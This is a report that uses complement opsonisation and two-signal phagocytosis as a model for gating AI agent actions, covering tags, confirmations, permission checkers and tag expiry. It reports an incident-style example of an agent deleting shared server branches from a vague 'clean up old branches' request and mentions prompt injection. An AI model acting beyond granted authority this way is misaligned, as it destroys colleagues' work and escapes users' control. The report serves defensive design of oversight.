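# Opsonisation and the Two-Signal Requirement as a Model for Approving AI Actions Before They Run

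## What opsonisation is and how it maps onto approving an AI action

Opsonisation is the coating of a particle, such as a bacterium or a dying cell, with proteins called opsonins, which help immune cells called phagocytes bind and swallow it. The main phagocytes are macrophages, monocytes and neutrophils. Some opsonins are antibodies, mainly of the class IgG. Others belong to complement, a set of more than 30 blood proteins made mostly in the liver. Jules Bordet discovered complement in the 1890s as a heat-sensitive substance in plasma that increased the bacteria-killing power of immune serum, according to *The complement system and innate immunity*, a chapter of W. W. Norton's textbook *Janeway's Immunobiology*.

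Phagocytes can hold a complement-coated particle at their surface and take it in only when they receive a further signal. Designers of AI systems must decide whether to require a similar second signal when a system proposes an action that is hard to reverse, such as deleting files. They can let the action run once it is marked as permitted, or they can also make it wait for a separate approval.

### How complement marks a surface

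The central protein is C3, the most abundant complement protein in plasma. Three pathways each assemble an enzyme, called a C3 convertase, that cuts C3 in two. The classical pathway starts when a protein named C1q binds to a microbe or to antibody already attached to one. The lectin pathway starts when other proteins bind to sugars that are common on microbes, such as mannose. The alternative pathway needs no recognition step, because a little C3 is always reacting spontaneously with water.

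The small piece, C3a, promotes inflammation. The large piece, C3b, changes shape and exposes a highly reactive chemical bond, which can attach C3b to almost any nearby biological surface. *Complement System Part II* (Merle, Noe and colleagues, 2015) explains that water inactivates the bond within a few milliseconds if it meets no surface. C3b therefore tends to stay where the cascade began, and up to 1,000 molecules can settle around a single convertase.

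The reactive bond does not distinguish a chemical group on a human cell from the same group on a pathogen (Janeway, Travers and Walport, 2001, *The complement system and innate immunity*, an earlier edition of the same textbook chapter). What happens next depends on protective proteins, which healthy human cells carry and also recruit from the plasma. Some of these proteins break up convertases, and some help the enzyme factor I trim C3b to a shorter form, iC3b. Most microbes lack this protection, so the C3b on them builds new convertases, which deposit more C3b. According to Merle and colleagues, complement attacks everything that is not specifically protected.

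Trimming C3b to iC3b stops the amplification, because iC3b cannot form a convertase. But iC3b stays attached to the surface as a mark and is itself an opsonin. *The crystal structure of iC3b-CR3 αI reveals a modular recognition* calls it "the main opsonin". Phagocytes bind C3b through complement receptor 1 (CR1) and iC3b through complement receptor 3 (CR3).

### Binding and ingestion

When a receptor binds its fragment, the particle sticks to the outside of the phagocyte and remains intact. Ingestion is a separate step, in which the cell pushes its membrane around the particle, encloses it in an internal sac, and merges that sac with compartments full of acid and digestive enzymes. These destroy the particle, so the cell can no longer release it.

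Attachment and ingestion are most clearly separate with CR1. According to W. W. Norton's chapter, C3b bound to CR1 cannot cause ingestion by itself. But a macrophage will ingest bacteria held on its CR1 receptors once C5a, a small fragment released later in the complement cascade, has activated the cell. *Complement Receptors and Their Role in Leukocyte Recruitment and Phagocytosis* (Vandendriessche, Cambier and colleagues, 2021) also describes CR1 as attaching particles, with ingestion usually following through CR3, or through Fc receptors, which bind IgG antibody on the same particle. This view goes back to binding experiments from 1975, which *Activation of Macrophage Complement Receptors for Phagocytosis* cites.

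W. W. Norton's chapter treats iC3b binding to CR3 as sufficient on its own, but Merle and colleagues write that CR3 works mainly alongside other stimuli, such as inflammatory signalling proteins, which switch the receptor into a shape that binds iC3b more tightly. They suggest that this need for prior activation may keep phagocytes from responding to the few iC3b molecules that are always present on healthy cells because C3 reacts spontaneously with water. This explanation is a hypothesis, but it describes the part of the biology that most resembles a safety check.

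Even the rule for CR1 has an exception. *Purified complement C3b triggers phagocytosis and activation of human neutrophils* reports that C3b drove ingestion directly through CR1. The requirement for a second signal is therefore common in immunity but not universal, and it depends on the receptor and the state of the cell.

### An agent, an action and a gate

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools. Agents "move money, delete records, and send messages" for their users (Li and Zhao, 2026, *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*). The model only produces text. Some of that text is a tool call, which is a request for the surrounding software to run a command or contact a service. Each proposed tool call is an action, and because the software has to carry it out, the software can also hold it back.

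An approval gate is the point at which an action waits for the signals it needs. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a documentation page for the company's coding agent Codex, describes one. Codex works inside a sandbox, which limits which files a command can change and whether it can reach the network. Routine commands inside the sandbox run without review. When Codex needs to go beyond these limits, it requests approval, and the action waits while a person or a separate reviewer model decides. If the action is approved, it runs. If it is denied, Codex receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way or ask the user.

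A permission checker is a model that decides in the user's place. Such checkers are now ordinary commercial software. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, have run with one by default on several subscription plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user asks the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work on a software project, and copies may exist on both the user's machine and a server shared with colleagues. The agent lists the branches on the server, builds a pattern to select which ones to remove, and issues a command to delete them. Anthropic wants its checker to block this command because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the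 local copies.

Two things could be missing here. The first is an authorisation tag, a written or machine-readable statement that the action falls within what the user has permitted. It might be a rule in a settings file or a sentence the user typed. Li and Zhao use set notation for the condition the tag should certify. If *A* is the authority the user granted and auth(*a*) is the authority that action *a* exercises, the action is within bounds when auth(*a*) ⊆ *A*. If the user granted authority over local branches only, deleting branches on the server falls outside *A*, even though "clean up old branches" describes both deletions equally well.

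The second is a confirming signal, a yes from a person or a program that the gate requires in addition to the tag. In the example, the gate could show the user a list of the branches on the server and run the command only after the user agrees to it. Neither a settings rule that permits branch deletion nor a yes to a command that no permission covers would be enough by itself.

### The mapping and where it is loose

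| In the body | At the approval gate | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Particle | Proposed action | Command to delete branches on the server |
| Opsonin (C3b or iC3b) | Authorisation tag | Statement that the user permits this deletion |
| Receptor binds the opsonin | Gate recognises the tag | Software matches the command to the statement |
| Second signal, such as C5a | Confirming signal | Separate yes to the listed branches |
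| Ingestion | Execution | Server deletes the branches |

An opsonin marks a thing for destruction, while an authorisation tag marks an action as permitted, but both license a step that is hard to undo. This difference in meaning also changes who benefits from restraint. When a phagocyte doesn't ingest a healthy cell, the cell itself survives. Holding the deletion command at the gate protects the branches and the people who work on them.

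A second weakness is that the body's second signals are often not independent of the opsonin. A confirmation is useful because it can be right when the tag is wrong, but these signals often share an origin with the tag. The enzyme that releases C5a forms only where C3b has already been deposited. IgG antibody, which can trigger ingestion through Fc receptors, can also start the classical pathway that deposits C3b. The second signal may even alter the tag. Merle and colleagues describe how activated phagocytes release elastase, an enzyme that can turn C3b into iC3b, the form that CR3 binds. An approval gate built the same way would let a mistaken tag help produce its own confirmation.

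C5a also differs from a user's confirmation in scope. It activates the whole cell, which can then ingest whatever bacteria its CR1 receptors are holding, whereas a confirmation can apply to a single command. Codex has a narrow form of this. After its reviewer denies an action, the user can approve a single retry. OpenAI specifies that the approval covers only that exact action, not similar later ones, and the retry still goes through the reviewer, which can refuse again. Because the approval is tied to one action, it resembles C3b more than C5a, since C3b is fixed to one surface and loses its ability to attach if it drifts away.

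Finally, a gate has choices that don't fit in the table. The outside check that Li and Zhao recommend can permit an action, escalate it to a human or narrow it. Narrowing the deletion would remove only local branches instead of branches on the server, which might be all the user wanted.

### Two meanings of "false positive"

The terms "false positive" and "false negative" swap meanings between immunology and permission checking. In the body, a false positive is a healthy cell that a phagocyte swallows. Running an action corresponds to swallowing a cell, so the equivalent error is running a harmful or unauthorised action. Studies of permission checkers call that error a false negative, because for them a positive result is a finding of danger. Anthropic defines its checker's false positive rate as the fraction of benign actions it blocks, and the false negative rate as the fraction of dangerous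 actions it lets through.

The meaning of an immune term in an AI paper depends on what the immune response stands for. *Agent-Native Immune System* (Shen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "Autoimmunity Rate" for AI agents, defined as the rate of false-positive interventions, in which the defence acts against something harmless. That makes sense in the paper's analogy, where the immune response is the block. In this report, the immune response corresponds to running the action, so autoimmunity would be the opposite error, running a harmful action.

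To avoid this confusion, the rest of the report uses two plainer terms. A *wrongful execution* is a harmful or unauthorised action that runs, such as deleting server branches that colleagues still needed. A *wrongful block* is a legitimate action that the gate stops, such as deleting those branches when the user had said they wanted them gone. In the body, the counterpart of a wrongful block is a bacterium that a phagocyte binds but fails to ingest. Neither term covers the time an action spends waiting for confirmation, which delays users even when the answer is correct.

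### Immune-inspired designs for AI agents

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a design for approving AI actions based on opsonisation, with its separation of binding from ingestion. Several works draw on immunity more generally. Shen and colleagues lay out a six-layer defence for agents, in which complement shares a layer with macrophages and natural killer cells. That layer's engineering counterparts are rule engines, detectors for known attack signatures and similar fixed checks. *WiP: COG-IMMUNE*, a work-in-progress abstract, describes a security system that progressively restricts an agent's actions as measured risk rises. Neither design makes execution depend on a tag plus a separate confirmation.

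The closest proposal takes its two-signal rule from gene regulation. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) compares human approval of an agent's actions to a coherent feed-forward loop. In one form of this circuit, a signal acts on a target gene both directly and through an intermediate, and the gene switches on only when both inputs are present. The circuit filters out brief pulses because they fade before the intermediate builds up. Banu's software counterpart is a gate at which an action needs "a second, independent approval", the same logical AND as in the table above. Banu uses immunity separately, as a model for layered security against attacks such as prompt injection, in which material the agent reads contains planted instructions. Banu's comparison concerns interfaces and the structure of coordination and does not depend on cells and software sharing a mechanism, a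 limit that suits the opsonisation comparison equally well.

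## Cell experiments: when bound particles are taken in

The classic experiments on binding and ingestion share one design. Researchers coat sheep red blood cells with a chosen opsonin and add them to phagocytes growing on glass. They wash away the red cells that don't stick, then count under a microscope how many are on the surface of each phagocyte and how many are inside it.

IgG can cause ingestion by itself, so experiments that test complement alone have to exclude it. Experimenters usually start the classical pathway with IgM, an antibody class that Fc receptors for IgG do not recognise. They use serum from animals that lack the complement protein C5, because the full cascade would burst the red cells. Without C5 there is also no C5a, the textbook example of a second signal, so any activation of the phagocytes in these tests must come from another source.

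### Resting and activated macrophages

*Studies of the macrophage complement receptor* (Bianco, Griffin and Silverstein, 1975) compared resting and activated macrophages from the abdominal cavity of mice. The resting macrophages came from untreated mice, and the activated ones came from mice injected with thioglycollate broth, which causes inflammation.

Resting and activated macrophages both ingested red cells coated with IgG, but the activated ones took in 1.5 to 2 times as many. Resting macrophages bound complement-coated red cells avidly but ingested hardly any, while activated macrophages both bound and ingested them.

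Traces of IgG on the red cells could have explained this if activated macrophages responded to them more strongly. The three researchers tested this possibility by blocking the Fc receptors with an antibody. Activated macrophages then stopped ingesting IgG-coated red cells but still ingested complement-coated ones, so activation had changed what the complement receptors themselves could do.

Even resting cells occasionally ingested the particles they bound. Later in 1975, Griffin, Griffin and colleagues, in *Studies on the Mechanism of Phagocytosis*, let resting macrophages bind an average of 20 complement-coated red cells each. Fewer than 5% of the macrophages ingested any within 30 minutes. In another of their experiments, 11% did.

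### Recognition has to continue around the particle

Griffin and colleagues also asked whether contact at one point commits a macrophage to swallowing the whole particle. They described two possible mechanisms. In a trigger mechanism, ingestion runs to completion once enough receptors have engaged. In a zipper mechanism, the membrane advances around the particle only while its receptors keep binding fresh opsonin.

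To tell these apart, the group made red cells that carried working complement on one side only. They let fully coated red cells attach to activated macrophages at 4°C, a temperature at which macrophages can bind particles but not ingest them. They then added trypsin, an enzyme that cuts proteins, to disable the C3b on the exposed side of each red cell. The C3b in the contact zone, probably shielded by the receptors, still held the red cells to the macrophages. The group then warmed the cultures to 37°C.

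Without trypsin, 88% of the macrophages ingested red cells, an average of 16 each. With trypsin, only 9% did, an average of two each, and most macrophages still had about 20 red cells stuck to the outside. Trypsin had not damaged the macrophages. When the group added fresh mouse serum, which put new complement on the bare surfaces, 63% of the macrophages resumed ingesting red cells.

A similar experiment with IgG gave a similar result. Blocking the unoccupied Fc receptors after the red cells had attached cut the share of macrophages that ingested any from 76% to 8%. A large excess of IgG overcame the block, so the group could not fully exclude a trigger with a high threshold. The second part of *Studies on the mechanism of phagocytosis*, a follow-up by Griffin, Griffin and Silverstein, addressed this by keeping the amount of antibody constant on lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell. Macrophages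 ingested lymphocytes that had IgG spread over their whole surface. When the same number of IgG molecules had gathered at one pole, the macrophages bound the lymphocytes but did not ingest them.

Macrophages did not ingest the half-coated red cells because the first signal, the complement coat, was incomplete. The second signal was present, since the macrophages were already active. When Griffin and colleagues thinned the coat evenly, binding and ingestion fell together, and the team found no density at which active macrophages mostly bound red cells without ingesting them.

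An approval gate can fail similarly if it matches a tag to only part of an action. Suppose the agent's pattern for old branches selects thirty, but the user's permission covers only ten of them. A gate that runs the whole command because it is a permitted kind of deletion behaves like a trigger, while one that checks every branch against the permission behaves like a zipper. A red cell that a macrophage has half enclosed is still intact, but the gate should finish checking before it deletes anything, because a deletion that stops at the eleventh branch has already removed ten.

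### Second signals that belong to one particle

Two kinds of addition can make resting macrophages ingest complement-coated particles. Some are attached to the particle itself, while others change the macrophage and so affect every particle bound to it.

IgG is the main example of a signal on the particle. Griffin and colleagues added IgG against red cells to resting macrophages that were holding complement-coated red cells. Less than 2 micrograms per millilitre was enough for 100 macrophages to ingest more than 250 red cells. When they first blocked the Fc receptors, they needed about 15 times as much IgG for the same effect.

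Newman and Johnston (1979) tested the combination in human neutrophils. In earlier work the C3b had always come with other serum proteins, so they purified C3, cut it with trypsin and put the resulting C3b on sheep red cells by itself. Neutrophils bound these red cells efficiently but did not ingest them or release the toxic oxygen compounds they use against microbes. Adding IgG, but not IgM, led to ingestion. Red cells that carried only the IgG hardly bound.

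Neither C3b nor IgG alone was enough to trigger ingestion, but the two together were. Newman and Johnston proposed that C3b holds the particle against the neutrophil, bringing the IgG into contact with an Fc receptor, which then starts ingestion. Ehlenberger and Nussenzweig had already found in 1977 that C3b and IgG were weak opsonins separately and much stronger in combination.

This is the closest that cell biology comes to the gate described earlier, with a tag and a confirmation both attached to one action. The resemblance is limited, because enough IgG can trigger uptake without complement. A gate with the same property would run an action that no permission covered if the confirmation was strong enough. That could be reasonable when the confirmation comes from the user, who can grant new authority, but it would be a fault when it comes from a permission checker, which is meant to check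 whether the user has already granted authority.

In *Segmental Response of the Macrophage Plasma Membrane to a Phagocytic Stimulus*, Griffin and Silverstein found that the stimulus to engulf one particle did not make a macrophage ingest another particle attached to it. The membrane responded only in the segment next to the particle that gave the stimulus. A resting macrophage can therefore swallow an IgG-coated particle while complement-coated red cells remain on its surface.

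### Second signals that change the whole cell

T lymphocytes, which coordinate many immune responses, can produce a signal of the other kind. In *Augmentation of macrophage complement receptor function in vitro*, Griffin and Griffin (1979) took fluid from cultures that contained both T lymphocytes and suitably stimulated macrophages, and added it to fresh resting macrophages. The resting cells' complement receptors, which had previously only attached particles, began to support ingestion.

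Aderem, Wright and colleagues measured the effect in their 1985 paper, *Ligated Complement Receptors Do Not Activate the Arachidonic Acid Cascade*. The table gives the share of mouse macrophages that ingested at least one red cell, with and without overnight treatment.

| Coat on the red cells | Resting macrophages | After the T-cell product |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse complement (probably both C3b and iC3b) | 10% | 64% |
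| Human C3b | 13% | 34% |
| Human iC3b | 14% | 46% |
| IgG | 86% | 83% |

The product acts on the whole cell, but it made complement far more effective at triggering ingestion while leaving the response to IgG almost unchanged. Macrophages could also ingest particles without releasing arachidonic acid, from which cells make inflammatory messengers. Complement-coated beads did not trigger its release even in treated macrophages, although IgG-coated beads did.

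Counting particles instead of macrophages makes the effect of treatment look smaller. In a separate experiment by Aderem and colleagues, 100 resting macrophages held between 1,000 and 1,700 complement-coated red cells. The roughly 20 that such macrophages ingested were therefore only one or two in every hundred attached. After treatment the figure was closer to one in ten, so most of the attached red cells still stayed outside. The inflammatory macrophages studied in 1975 had taken in most of theirs, so activation evidently comes in different strengths.

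Human monocytes, the blood cells from which many macrophages develop, behave similarly. In *Communication between receptors for different ligands on a single cell*, Wright, Licht and colleagues (1984) reported that cultured monocytes bound complement-coated particles without ingesting them. The monocytes ingested the particles vigorously after settling on fibronectin, a protein found in the tissue around cells, or after exposure to phorbol esters, chemicals that turn on signalling enzymes inside the cell. The effect of fibronectin was reversible.

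Wright and Silverstein (1982), in *Tumor-promoting phorbol esters stimulate C3b and C3b' receptor-mediated phagocytosis*, tested whether phorbol ester makes monocytes ingest anything that touches them. They attached red cells to monocytes with concanavalin A, a plant protein that sticks cells together. Monocytes treated with phorbol ester did not ingest these red cells. The activated cells still needed complement on the particle and receptors to recognise it.

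According to one account, given by Griffin and Mullinax (1984) in *Augmentation of Macrophage Complement Receptor Function in Vitro*, complement receptors on resting macrophages are fixed in place, and the T-cell product frees them to move within the membrane. Griffin and Mullinax tested this with macrophages on a complement-coated surface. Receptors that can move drift to the underside and get stuck there, so the upper side can no longer bind red cells.

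Griffin and Mullinax mixed the product with the sugar L-fucose, which probably stops the product from attaching to the macrophage. The receptors then did not move, and ingestion fell from about 200 red cells per 100 macrophages to 37. They proposed that mobile receptors either cluster or join with signalling molecules beneath the membrane.

### How activation reaches CR3

Researchers later worked out much of the chain of events that activates CR3, an integrin, one of a family of receptors that cells also use to grip surfaces. Part of CR3 projects outside the cell, and a short tail lies inside. This is called inside-out activation because a signal inside the cell changes the outer part of the receptor.

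1. A signal reaches some other receptor on the phagocyte. It may be an inflammatory messenger, or a microbial component such as lipopolysaccharide, from the outer membrane of certain bacteria, which a Toll-like receptor detects.
2. The signals converge on Rap1, a small protein that works as a switch. *The Activation and Regulation of β2 Integrins in Phagocytes and Phagocytosis* describes how rising calcium and related messengers activate the enzymes that turn Rap1 on.
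3. Active Rap1 binds a linking protein called RIAM and brings another protein, talin-1, to the inner tail of CR3. A further protein, kindlin-3, also takes part.
4. CR3 changes shape. Its outer part extends into a form that binds iC3b tightly, as *Comparative Anatomy of Phagocytic and Immunological Synapses* explains.
5. CR3 molecules that are holding iC3b send signals back into the cell. These drive the assembly of actin, the protein filaments that move the membrane, and the cell takes the particle in. If Griffin and Mullinax were right about mobility, the receptors probably also cluster at this stage.

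Genetic evidence supports the role of Rap1. *Phagocytic Integrins* cites work showing that integrins activate less in mouse macrophages that lack CalDAG-GEF1, one of the enzymes that turn Rap1 on. The review also describes Rap1 as a point where several pathways meet, although the route from Toll-like receptors to Rap1 is still poorly defined.

Activation can also change how many receptors are available. *Expression of the phagocytic receptors αMβ2 and αXβ2* reports that unstimulated neutrophils keep about 95% of their CR3 in internal stores, and that stimulation quickly moves CR3 to the surface, raising the amount there six- to sevenfold.

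*Regulator of G-Protein Signalling-14 (RGS14) Regulates the Activation of αMβ2 Integrin* attributes binding to inside-out activation, and uptake to the signals that return from the bound receptor. If tight binding needs activation, resting macrophages should struggle to hold complement-coated red cells, but in the older experiments they held about 20 each. A likely reason is that a heavily coated red cell makes many weak bonds that together keep it in place.

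The chain also shows that the second signal for CR3 works partly by changing how the receptor recognises the opsonin. An approval gate that copied CR3 would respond to a general signal by accepting weaker matches between actions and permissions. A confirming signal at a gate should instead add a separate requirement and leave the reading of the tag as strict as before.

### Confirming one action or switching the mode

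IgG on a particle resembles a user's approval of one command. A T-cell product, a phorbol ester or C5a resembles an agent-wide setting that lets every action with a recognised tag run without further confirmation.

Calling both arrangements "two-signal approval" hides their different trade-offs. Confirming each action means waiting each time, but a mistaken approval affects only one action. A permissive mode requires only one decision, but the tag is then the only protection until the mode ends. If the agent has misread "clean up old branches" as covering the server, a mode switched on an hour earlier for routine edits will not catch the mistake.

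The biology suggests two ways to limit a permissive mode. One is to restrict what the mode covers. The T-cell product, for example, strengthens the complement route without affecting the IgG route. Similarly, a user might let an agent edit files freely but require confirmation for deletions.

The other is to control how the mode starts. Griffin and Griffin found that the T-cell product appeared only in cultures where macrophages had already ingested particles through their Fc receptors. Antibody therefore recognises a specific target before the general loosening begins. Software could similarly relax its demands after a run of confirmed actions, but those confirmations would be evidence about the earlier actions, and a new command might differ from them in a way that makes it harmful.

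These experiments cannot show whether either kind of second signal prevents mistakes. Nearly all the targets were foreign red cells that the experimenters had deliberately coated, so they were not cells that a phagocyte should have left alone. The counts measure how often ingestion followed binding, but they include no equivalent of a wrongly executed action. That would require healthy cells from the same animal that had been coated with opsonin by mistake.

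### Where binding is enough

IgG is the clearest case in which one signal is enough. In *Complement receptor 3 mediates both sinking phagocytosis and phagocytic cup formation*, Walbaum, Ambrosy and colleagues (2021) filmed living mouse macrophages in three dimensions as they met human red cells. The macrophages enclosed IgG-coated red cells within two to three minutes and left few outside. Macrophages whose Fc receptors lacked a working signalling part ingested almost none. The need for a second signal is therefore a feature of complement receptors, not of phagocytosis in general.

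Phagocytes may need less support to take in particles coated with IgG than those coated with complement because IgG is the more specific tag. The body makes specific IgG only after exposure to an infectious agent, whereas complement can coat a surface at the first encounter. This explanation is an inference from the pattern, and no experiment has tested whether phagocytes evolved that way for that reason. An approval gate could follow the same principle by running an action on its tag alone when the user has named that exact action, and asking for confirmation when the tag comes from a broad rule.

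Walbaum and colleagues also filmed macrophages with red cells that carried complement but no IgG. The macrophages came from untreated mice, so they were resting by the standards of 1975, yet they sometimes ingested the red cells. Some red cells entered quickly, while others sank slowly through a narrow opening. In macrophages lacking the signalling enzyme Syk, this slow entry took 10 to 25 minutes. Uptake was much less efficient than with IgG, and many red cells stayed outside.

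Walbaum and colleagues found that macrophages without CR3 ingested almost no complement-coated red cells. They also found no sign that resident macrophages from the mouse abdomen make CR1. The 1975 papers' results from resting mouse macrophages are therefore probably about CR3, although the papers describe a receptor for C3b.

Sporadic ingestion is consistent with those results. In the older counts, 5 to 14% of resting macrophages ingested at least one complement-coated red cell, and filming makes such events easier to see. Sporadic ingestion does rule out a strict version of the rule, in which CR3 never leads to ingestion until a separate signal arrives.

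Giant cells are a different kind of exception. They form when macrophages fuse, often around material too large for one cell to swallow. Milde, Ritter and colleagues (2015), in *Multinucleated Giant Cells Are Specialized for Complement-Mediated Phagocytosis and Large Target Destruction*, produced them from mouse macrophages and compared them with unfused macrophages from the same cultures. The giant cells ingested more complement-coated red cells, even after the researchers divided the count by the number of macrophages that had fused. The increase depended on CR3, although the giant cells did not make more of it.

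Phorbol ester markedly increased the ingestion of complement-coated red cells by the unfused macrophages but did not change ingestion by the giant cells. Milde and colleagues concluded that CR3 on giant cells is already active. The second signal has become part of the cell's permanent state, like a permissive mode that somebody turns on while setting up a system and never reviews. Someone who tested only such a cell would conclude that binding was sufficient, and would miss the earlier step that made it so.

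The CR1 exception is the hardest to interpret because it conflicts with Newman and Johnston's findings in human neutrophils. *Purified complement C3b triggers phagocytosis and activation of human neutrophils* (2023) reports that neutrophils ingested and killed *E. coli* carrying purified C3b without serum. Antibodies that blocked CR1 greatly reduced uptake, but those that blocked CR3 did not.

The same researchers got a weaker result with plastic beads. Neutrophils bound C3b-coated beads strongly but took in only a fraction of them, whereas they took in most IgG-coated beads. Most neutrophils attached to flat glass coated with C3b, but fewer spread out as if to engulf the surface than on IgG-coated glass. When an experimenter used fine glass pipettes to hold a single bead against a single neutrophil, the neutrophil usually engulfed it in one to two minutes. This method forces longer and firmer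 contact than a neutrophil would normally have, which may have favoured ingestion.

*Purified complement C3b triggers phagocytosis and activation of human neutrophils* offers two explanations for the difference between bacteria and beads. Molecules in the bacterial outer membrane may have acted as a second stimulus through other receptors, which would preserve the two-signal rule, with the target itself supplying the second signal. Alternatively, C3b may have been denser on the bacteria, or freer to move and gather under the neutrophil's receptors, which would mean that a strong enough tag is sufficient on its own. The experiments show that CR1 can lead to ingestion, but not which explanation is correct. The bead results are closer to what Newman and Johnston saw.

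CRIg, a complement receptor on tissue-resident macrophages, including those in the liver, is sometimes proposed as another exception. It binds both C3b and iC3b, and Vandendriessche and colleagues list complement-mediated phagocytosis among its functions. *Vitamin D upregulates the macrophage complement receptor immunoglobulin in innate immunity* also lists it among the receptors that promote phagocytosis in human macrophages.

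That is weaker than showing that binding to CRIg is enough. Walbaum and colleagues filmed mouse macrophages that make CRIg, but CRIg did not make up for the loss of CR3. They suggest that it may help hold particles in place. Liver macrophages could behave differently, so CRIg is still only a possible exception.

Whether a cell needs CR4, a close relative of CR3, to ingest a target can depend on the cell and the target. Milde and colleagues found that giant cells ingested complement-coated red cells equally well without CR4. *Efficient complement-mediated clearance of immunosuppressed T cells by macrophages* reports that macrophages stopped ingesting complement-coated T lymphocytes only when researchers blocked both CR3 and CR4. Blocking receptors shows which ones take a particle in, but not whether they needed to be activated first.

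"Binding alone is insufficient" therefore holds best for CR3 on resting macrophages, where it describes a large difference in rate. For CR1 on human neutrophils, it holds when the target is a red cell, largely holds for beads, and may fail for bacteria. In macrophages that are already strongly activated, complement covering the whole particle is enough for uptake. A software gate can be stricter than any of these cells because it can refuse every action that lacks a confirmation, whereas even a resting macrophage occasionally takes in a particle coated only with complement.

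## Evidence from animals and patients: what wrongful clearance costs

In the 1970s a group at the US National Institutes of Health coated healthy red cells with complement in the laboratory, labelled them with radioactive chromium and injected them into guinea pigs or human volunteers. Blood samples showed how many cells were still circulating, and radioactivity in the liver and spleen showed where most of the rest had gone.

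The group set the strength of the coat by changing the number of antibody sites on each red cell that could start the classical pathway. Most of the experiments used IgM. Macrophages have no receptor for IgM, as *How Do Red Blood Cells Die?* notes, so complement was the only working tag in those experiments.

### Hold, expiry and release

*Role of Antibody and Complement in the Immune Clearance and Destruction* (Schreiber and Frank, 1972) describes how guinea pigs cleared red cells coated with IgM. With 117 IgM sites per cell, between 50% and 75% of the injected cells left the circulation within five minutes, mostly for the liver. Most of them returned over the next two hours and then survived normally. With 234 sites, about 80% disappeared within five minutes and fewer returned. Fewer than 60 sites had no effect. Guinea pigs born without C4, a protein the classical pathway needs, did not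 trap the cells.

People responded similarly. In *Studies on the In Vivo Effects of Antibody* (1974), Atkinson and Frank returned volunteers' own red cells to them with IgM attached. The threshold for clearance was 20 sites per cell. At 80 sites, more than 75% of the cells left the circulation within ten minutes, though some gradually reappeared.

Two years later, in *The Role of Complement in the Clearance of Cold Agglutinin-Sensitized Erythrocytes*, Jaffe, Atkinson and Frank removed the antibody before the injection, so that any trapping was due to complement alone. They used a cold agglutinin, an IgM antibody that binds red cells in the cold and releases them at body temperature. After the antibody had caused complement to attach to the cells, the researchers warmed them and washed the antibody away.

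| Antibody sites used to coat each cell | Volunteers | Initially trapped in the liver | Returned by 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 2 | 12% | about 95% |
| 150 | 5 | 39% | about 79% |
| 300 | 2 | 67% | about 50% |

The 1976 paper is unclear about whether the last column gives shares of the trapped cells or of all the injected cells. The volunteers permanently lost about a third of the injected cells with the heaviest coat if the shares are of trapped cells, or about half if they are of all injected cells. On either reading, they lost 5% or less of the cells with the lightest coat.

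Jaffe and colleagues thought the red cells returned to the circulation because their coat had been trimmed. The enzyme factor I, which shortens C3b to iC3b, can help cut it further, leaving only a small fragment called C3d on the cell. When the team trimmed the coat to C3d before injection, the red cells circulated normally. In culture, 80 to 99% of human macrophages bound at least three red cells with the untrimmed coat, but only 4 to 7% did so after trimming. The team proposed that a liver macrophage holds a coated cell until it either ingests the cell or can no longer hold it because the coat has been trimmed.

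Nobody watched this happen inside a liver. Another possible explanation is that complement stiffens red cells so that they get stuck in narrow vessels, and trimming makes them flexible again. But stiff red cells usually end up in the spleen, while these went to the liver at every dose.

The complement tag stays on the cell after it expires. In a companion paper, Schreiber and Frank kept IgM-coated red cells in fresh serum for an hour before injecting them. The cells still tested positive for complement with antibodies against C3, but the liver no longer trapped them.

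An approval gate could copy this by giving each authorisation tag an expiry time. If no confirmation arrives by then, the action lapses without running, and the tag remains only as a record. In the body, the enzyme that ends the hold comes from the plasma, not the macrophage. A gate could similarly enforce the deadline itself, so that an absent approver or a crashed checker cannot leave an action pending indefinitely.

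The heavier losses at higher doses are a reason not to copy the body too closely. A thick enough coat led to permanent removal even though the researchers had supplied no second signal. An approval gate should not count ten settings rules that all permit a deletion as a confirmation.

### Adding IgG

Schreiber and Frank also coated red cells with IgG, which can start complement and engages Fc receptors. These cells left the circulation more slowly than those coated with IgM, but they did not return. With 17 sites per cell, about 90% were cleared within two hours, mostly by the spleen. Guinea pigs without C4 cleared IgG-coated cells much less efficiently, although a very heavy coat of IgG overcame the deficit. In the whole animal, as in Newman and Johnston's neutrophils, neither IgG nor complement worked well without the other.

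That combination can also destroy cells the body needs. *Complement activating ABO anti-A IgM/IgG act synergistically to cause erythrophagocytosis* investigated a patient with blood group A who lost red cells after receiving platelets from a group O donor. Group O plasma contains antibodies against the A molecule on the patient's red cells. In the laboratory, phagocytes ingested fewer than 5% of red cells that carried complement alone and at most 2% of those that carried only a low dose of anti-D, an IgG antibody. When the cells carried both, phagocytes ingested 30% or 51%, depending on the anti-D used. With the donor's plasma, they ingested 14% of red cells when complement was active and no significant share when it was not.

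The two-signal requirement gave the patient little protection, because a single transfusion could supply both signals. The donor's antibodies recognised the A molecule correctly, but it belonged on the patient's cells. A permission checker can fail similarly if it reads the same mistaken settings file that produced the tag.

### Cold agglutinin disease

In cold agglutinin disease, the immune system makes IgM antibodies against the person's own red cells. The antibodies attach in the cooler parts of the body, start the classical complement pathway, and fall off as the blood warms, leaving complement on the cells. Bartolmäs, Mayer and Salama (2026), in *Complement inhibition by sutimlimab in cold agglutinin disease*, list three possible fates for a coated red cell: a phagocyte ingests it, it survives because the coat is trimmed to C3d, or complement bursts it.

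Jaffe and colleagues noted that most patients lose red cells only slowly, although their circulating cells are heavily coated with C3. Expiry and release probably help to explain this. The C3d that remains also seems to protect the cells. When the team loaded red cells with as much C3d as they could, the same cold agglutinin could no longer add fresh complement, but an IgM antibody against a different surface molecule still could.

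A recent drug trial suggests how much the remaining losses lower haemoglobin. Sutimlimab blocks C1s, an enzyme at the start of the classical pathway, so it prevents tagging without changing the phagocytes. Röth, Berentsen and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term efficacy and safety of continued complement C1s inhibition with sutimlimab*, followed 39 patients whose haemoglobin averaged 9.3 grams per decilitre at the start. For comparison, Bartolmäs and colleagues give a normal range of 11.8 to 15.8 for one of their female patients. After 26 weeks the average was 11.5 with the drug and 9.4 with a placebo. The placebo group then switched to sutimlimab and reached an average of 11.7 within five weeks.

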